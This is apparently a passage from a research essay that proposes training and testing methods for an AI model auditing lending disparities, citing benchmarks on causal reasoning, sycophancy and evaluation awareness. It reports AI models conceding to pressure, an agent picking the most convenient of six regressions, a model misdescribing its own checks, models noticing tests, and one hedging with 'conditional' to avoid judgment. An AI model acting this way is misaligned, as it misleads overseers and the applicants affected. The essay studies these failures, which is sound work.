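These experiments demonstrate useful parts of a training method, but only on quiz questions, forecasts and significance tests. The application to disputes about disparities described below is a proposal.

The training would need matched explanations, in which the lender gives the same reply and only the facts in the file differ. In the loan-products case, for example, the lender would always say that B's applicants chose unsecured loans, and the right verdict would depend on what they first requested:

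| B applicants who first asked for a secured loan | Verdict to reward |
|---|---|
| 300 | Dissolved: applicants chose their own products |
| 550 | Reduced to 10 points, which come from steering |
| 800 | Standing: steering accounts for all 20 points |

The developer would then vary the tone, length and apparent authority of the reply independently of the facts. A confident compliance manager would be right as often as a hesitant one, and a memo would support the wrong conclusion as often as the right one, so the model could earn more reward only by reading the records. Combining both kinds of example worked in some of the settings that Ma and colleagues tested, though their experiment did not include impressive but unsound evidence.

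Like Miao and colleagues, a developer could refuse any reward to a model that changes its finding without running a comparison. But the model could easily satisfy that rule with a useless comparison, such as one that adjusts for biased ratings. The program that generates the records must therefore also store how the ratings arose, so that the reward can depend on whether the comparison was appropriate. The file must also contain enough information for the model to judge this itself. If free choice and steering produce identical files, the model can learn only which story the developer used more often.

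The simulated lender should also answer questions. When the model asks for the fraud system's totals, the lender should sometimes provide totals that explain the gap, sometimes provide totals that explain 4 points of it, and sometimes refuse. Otherwise, the training would give the model no reason to ask.

**Reward for partial answers.** Since many explanations account for only part of a gap, the reward could depend on how close the model's remaining gap, *g*, is to the correct one, *g*\*. One possibility adapts the formula for *p*-values in *Fisher-R1*:

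reward = *e*^(−|*g* − *g*\*| / 4)

If the correct remainder is 10 points, a model that reports 8 receives a reward of 0.61. A model that withdraws the finding completely receives 0.08, as does one that leaves it at 20. A developer who considers one of these mistakes worse could penalise it more heavily. The verdict would need a separate reward.

Some explanations will be impossible to check. If the developer rewards the model for guessing the hidden truth, and such explanations are true in 80% of the training files, the model will learn to accept them all. A Brier reward would instead teach it to give each one an 80% probability, but that number would only reflect how often such explanations are true in the developer's files. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, since good evidence can point to the wrong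 answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. By that standard, the developer should reward the model for reporting that the fraud alerts are untested and asking for the totals, even in files where the alerts do fully explain the disparity.

A lender's satisfaction would be a poor substitute for any of these rewards. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, and a lender has more reason than most users to prefer agreement. Training an auditor on lenders' ratings could therefore undo the rest of its training.

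Invented files also make disputes look simpler than they are. A developer can decide that 40% of an officer's rating is prejudice, but nobody could determine that share for Harvard's personal rating. If the training contains only cases with one right answer, the model may learn to give a single figure when the evidence supports a range. Some files should therefore leave the cause of the ratings unresolved, and training should reward the model for reporting the gap both with and without adjusting for the ratings.

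## How should a model that audits for disparities be tested?

An auditor that does well on its training files may have learned to judge explanations, or it may have learned only to recognise the kind of file its developer writes. Researchers have published tests of causal reasoning, data analysis and behaviour under pressure, but mostly as separate tasks. The design proposed here combines their methods to test an auditor in a dispute over a disparity.

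### Files with a known cause

The tester has to know the right outcome, which is easiest when a program makes the lending decisions. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) contains 953 sets of test problems built in a similar way. A program draws a causal graph, uses a language model to turn the graph into a story, and generates a table of data from the same graph. The model under test sees the story and the table but not the graph, and ordinary code grades its answers.

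In one problem, farmers decide whether to irrigate based partly on a subsidy and partly on their soil's permeability, which nobody has measured. Irrigation and permeability both affect erosion. The model has to list the recorded variables that an analyst must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's effect on erosion, or answer that no adjustment will work. In an audit version, the model could do the same for the lender's factors, after the program has made the loan officers' ratings unfair.

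### Pairs that share a table

Free choice and steering can produce the same approval table, so the tester can build pairs of files that differ only in what B's applicants first asked for. The model gets credit for a pair only if it drops the finding in the file that shows free choice and keeps it in the file that shows steering. A model that accepts every explanation would judge half the files correctly but get no credit, because it would be wrong about one file in every pair.

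Ghassami (2026) proves in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* that the table alone can be insufficient even for measuring a direct effect. Suppose the lender approves 80% of A's secured applications and 70% of B's, and 40% of unsecured applications from both groups. The gap is 10 points for secured loans and zero for unsecured ones. If the product is a confounder, the direct effect of group membership is the average gap over all applicants, 55% of whom asked for secured loans, so it is 5.5 points. If the product is a mediator, the natural direct effect is the average gap over A's mix of products, which is 80% secured, so it is 8 points. The table is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the table can always give the right answer.

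The two figures would be the same if the gap were equal for both products. Ghassami also shows that the 5.5 points are meaningful whether or not the product is a mediator. If it is, they measure the effect of group membership when everyone's product is drawn at random from the overall mix. The grader should therefore accept 5.5 in both files if the model states what the figure measures.

A different kind of pair changes only the names. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models data on a drink that was either good or bad for health, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name every time, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four versions. Each model was right in two of the four versions, but none changed its answer when only the data changed. An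 audit test could swap the names of the two groups in the same way, to check whether the model tends to identify certain groups as victims regardless of the data.

### What to vary

The lender's reply should vary in four ways:

- The explanation is sound or unsound.
- The auditor can check it, or cannot.
- The lender gives it once, repeats it more firmly, or adds a claim of authority.
- Adjusting for the supplied factor makes the gap smaller or larger.

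This makes 24 combinations, and using 50 files for each gives 1,200 conversations. As in the proposed training, each tone should accompany sound and unsound explanations equally often, and a model should get credit for reporting an explanation as untested when it can't be checked.

A model that distrusts every explanation that shrinks a gap but accepts every one that enlarges it could do well in a test that featured only lenders, because lenders rarely volunteer a factor that enlarges a gap. A campaign group or an employee's lawyer might do so if they had commissioned the audit. In one test file, a group could correctly point out that B's applicants had stronger finances, and that the gap among similar applicants is 28 points instead of 20. In another, the same claim could be false.

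Some files should contain no real disparity, or too few applications to tell. Du and colleagues gave models data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the data showed bias in favour of men. Every model blamed either gender bias or Simpson's paradox, although the statistics supported neither. In the experiment by Balani and Panda, all 30 reports went wrong when the user asked for the strongest positive reading of a study too small to settle the question. Most treated the study's result as good evidence of no effect.

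### What to record

The tester should keep four records of each conversation:

| Record | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The remaining gap, in points | The model adjusted for the wrong factor or miscalculated |
| The stated probability before and after the reply | The model gave in to pressure, but not enough to change its verdict |
| The verdict | The model calculated correctly and then misdescribed the result |
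| The checks it ran | The model was right by luck, or tried many comparisons and reported a convenient one |

The list of checks should come from the computer's log rather than the model's own account, which may be wrong, as Basta and colleagues found with Ministral 8B. Logs can also show how a model chose its result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same regression on six outcomes and picked one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". A reader who saw only that regression would not know about the other five.

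The tester should ask for probabilities in a separate copy of the conversation, since the question itself might make the model more careful.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, can be used both to reward a model in training and to grade it in testing. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

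Suppose two auditors each read a matched pair of files and give the probability that applicants chose their own products. Both start at 50%. The lender then says, in both files, that the applicants chose freely. The Brier scores are in brackets:

| | Free-choice file | Steering file | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both auditors, before the reply | 50% (0.25) | 50% (0.25) | 0.25 |
| First auditor, after the reply | 90% (0.01) | 90% (0.81) | 0.41 |
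| Second auditor, after the reply | 90% (0.01) | 10% (0.01) | 0.01 |

The two auditors look equally good in the free-choice file. But the steering file shows that the first auditor believed the lender's reply without reading the application records, and would have done better to ignore the reply.

If neither file contained those records, the best possible average would be 0.25, which a model would get by answering 50% both times. The tester should score these pairs separately. Otherwise, a model that correctly answers 50% on them will look worse than one tested on easier files.

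### Three auditors

The verdicts should be scored separately. Suppose three auditors, P, Q and R, each judge 100 sound explanations and 100 unsound ones. The same formulas as before give discernment (*d*′) and readiness to concede (*c*), where a lower *c* means the auditor concedes more readily.

| Auditor | Withdrew after a sound explanation | Withdrew after an unsound one | *d*′ | *c* | Total errors |
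|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 80 |
| Q | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 50 |
| R | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 85 |

Q is much better than P or R at distinguishing sound explanations from unsound ones, and R is only slightly better than P. A test that counted only mistaken withdrawals would still rank R first, mainly because R rarely withdraws anything. R also keeps 80 findings that the lender has properly explained. With 100 explanations of each kind, the sampling error on *d*′ is between 0.2 and 0.3, which is small enough to separate Q from the other two but too large to rank P and R.

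For explanations that are only partly right, the tester can score the remaining gap instead, as in the proposed training.

### Setting the threshold

Let *w* be the harm from wrongly withdrawing a finding and *k* the harm from wrongly keeping one. The auditor should withdraw a finding when the probability that the explanation is sound exceeds *w*/(*w* + *k*). The reasoning is the same as for Kline and Walters's rule for investigating employers.

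Which of the three auditors is best also depends on *k* and *w*. The weighted total of errors is 10*k* + 70*w* for P, 40*k* + 10*w* for Q, and 80*k* + 5*w* for R. Q is therefore the best choice unless *k* is more than twice *w*, in which case P is best, or *w* is more than eight times *k*, in which case R is best.

Whether P beats Q also depends on how many of the explanations are sound. If 80% of lenders' explanations were sound, P would beat Q whenever *k* was more than half of *w*. A test with equal numbers of sound and unsound explanations measures discernment well, but the bank should estimate how often explanations are sound in practice before it chooses a threshold.

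If the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate, a bank can move the threshold by applying a cut-off to them, without retraining the model. Improving discernment is harder but usually helps more. If both errors were equally bad and each auditor used its best threshold, P would still make about 70 errors and R about 69, compared with 44 for Q. The lender should not choose *w* by itself, because most of that harm falls on the applicants in B.

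### What existing tests cover

Leban and colleagues gave twelve models two exams, one of 100 tasks modelled on real datasets and a harder one of 200 tasks. The pass rates below cover only the questions with a right-or-wrong answer, including those where the right answer was to decline:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 65% |
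| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |

Claude Fable scored lower on the easier exam partly because safety filters blocked some of its answers. Before the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed problems that triggered those filters.

All twelve models could read the causal structure from the story. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that a question could be answered from the data when it couldn't. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones, which is worrying for explanations such as the fraud alerts. The models' 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value less than 95% of the time, mostly because they were too narrow.

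Leban and colleagues repeated 45 of the tasks ten times with three models. GPT-6 Astra's pass-or-fail results barely changed, but the other two models often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. An audit test should therefore run each file several times.

In 2025, the best model that Du and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43% of the marks across 15 statistical pitfalls, including Simpson's paradox. It scored 57% when the question named the factor to adjust for or gave similar help, and 33% when the question gave no hints. Models have improved quickly on such problems, so those scores are out of date. Removing hints is still a good way to test an auditor, because one that finds steering only when asked about it is much less useful.

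Other benchmarks test smaller parts of the task. *CausalFlip* (2026) has sets of questions about confounders, chains and colliders, designed so that models can't answer them from the wording alone. *RAudit* (2026) is closer to an auditor's situation. Each of its short stories contains a trap, such as Simpson's paradox, and a user who pushes for the wrong conclusion. Chang scores a model separately on accepting valid claims, rejecting invalid ones and declining to judge when the facts are insufficient. The third score can expose a model that uses caution to avoid giving an answer. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, answered 92% of one set of questions with "conditional".

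None of these benchmarks includes a principal who offers a true but insufficient reason for a disparity. High scores on them show that a model has some of the skills an auditor needs, but not that it will use those skills when the lender objects.

### How added context changes measured bias

*AgentFairBench* tests models that make decisions about people, but its methods are also useful for testing models that audit those decisions. It gives a model the same invented applicant six times, with names that suggest different combinations of race and gender. It also varies the instructions, which may require the model to decide at once, reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or indicate whether it needs more information.

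In 7,909 decisions by four models, these additions did not consistently increase the measured disparity. Four of the 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction showed a statistically significant difference between groups, all in hiring. The differences were small. In all four, names suggesting White men scored lowest on average, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

One instruction was a control that was as long as the request for step-by-step reasoning but didn't ask for any. Without it, an effect of prompt length could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. An audit test needs the same control because an insistent lender writes more than a calm one. The tester could compare each insistent message with a neutral message of the same length.

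In *AgentFairBench*, the researchers also plant a large known bias to check that the test detects it. The equivalent for an audit test is to run one dummy auditor that always concedes and another that never does, both of which should show no discernment.

### Are simulated files too clean?

A real lender's records contain typing errors, missing forms and emails that contradict each other. A model that behaves well in a tidy test may not behave well with records like these. *AgentFairBench* cites a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions against bias reduced disparities in models' hiring decisions in simplified tests, but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

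Some of the mess in real records is easy to simulate. Leban and colleagues replaced important variables with several noisy measurements and gave the true values for only a few rows. This harmed the models' numerical estimates much more than their judgments about what the data could show. An audit test could include misrecorded incomes and a memo that conflicts with the application forms. The tester could also take real loan applications and simulate only the lending decisions. This would preserve the relationships between income, debt and location, and the tester would still know what caused the gap.

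This answers only part of the objection, because a program can produce only the kinds of unfairness its designer thought of. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar cases. A failure is more informative, since a model that misses steering in a clean file is unlikely to find it in a messy one.

### Would the model recognise the test?

If a model is more careful when it suspects it is being tested, the results will overstate how good its judgment is in real audits. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures probably overstate how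 often models notice a test unprompted.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

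Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores next to test results. An audit tester could also compare the model's behaviour in the files it found most and least test-like. If the model wrongly withdrew 5% of findings in the first set and 30% in the second, the average would be misleading. Real disputes can also be used to check the model. When a fraud team supplies its totals a month after an audit, the bank can compare them with the probability the model gave at the time.

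### Cases with no agreed answer

Even experts with the full data sometimes disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the same data rigorously. Two agents found nearly the same negative relationship. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other suspected a confounder and kept adjusting.

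The agents often reached opposite conclusions, but an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of their 160 analyses. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40, and in 31 of those, most of them agreed that there was no major error. Newer agents may be harder to steer. In *Inference after coding agents*, 13 of 20 runs led with the same negative result on immigration even though the prompt leaned the other way. A tester should therefore repeat the test for each new model.

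In such cases, the tester can replace the single right answer with a range. Miao, Pritchard and Zou have agents run many plausible analyses and calculate how often the result is at least as extreme as the reported one. Suppose defensible analyses of a lender's file leave 3 to 14 points of the disparity unexplained. An auditor should get full credit for reporting that range and the reason for it, but lose marks for reporting only the 3. Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible, since the range would be too low if most of them adjusted for unfair ratings.

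The tester can also check whether a verdict follows from the auditor's own reasoning, even when there is no agreed answer. Chang uses a second model as a judge, without giving it the correct answers. The judge rejects a response if the reasoning disputes the user's claim but the conclusion accepts it, even if the conclusion is right. This would catch an auditor that notes a problem with the officers' ratings and then drops the finding, but not one that missed the problem.
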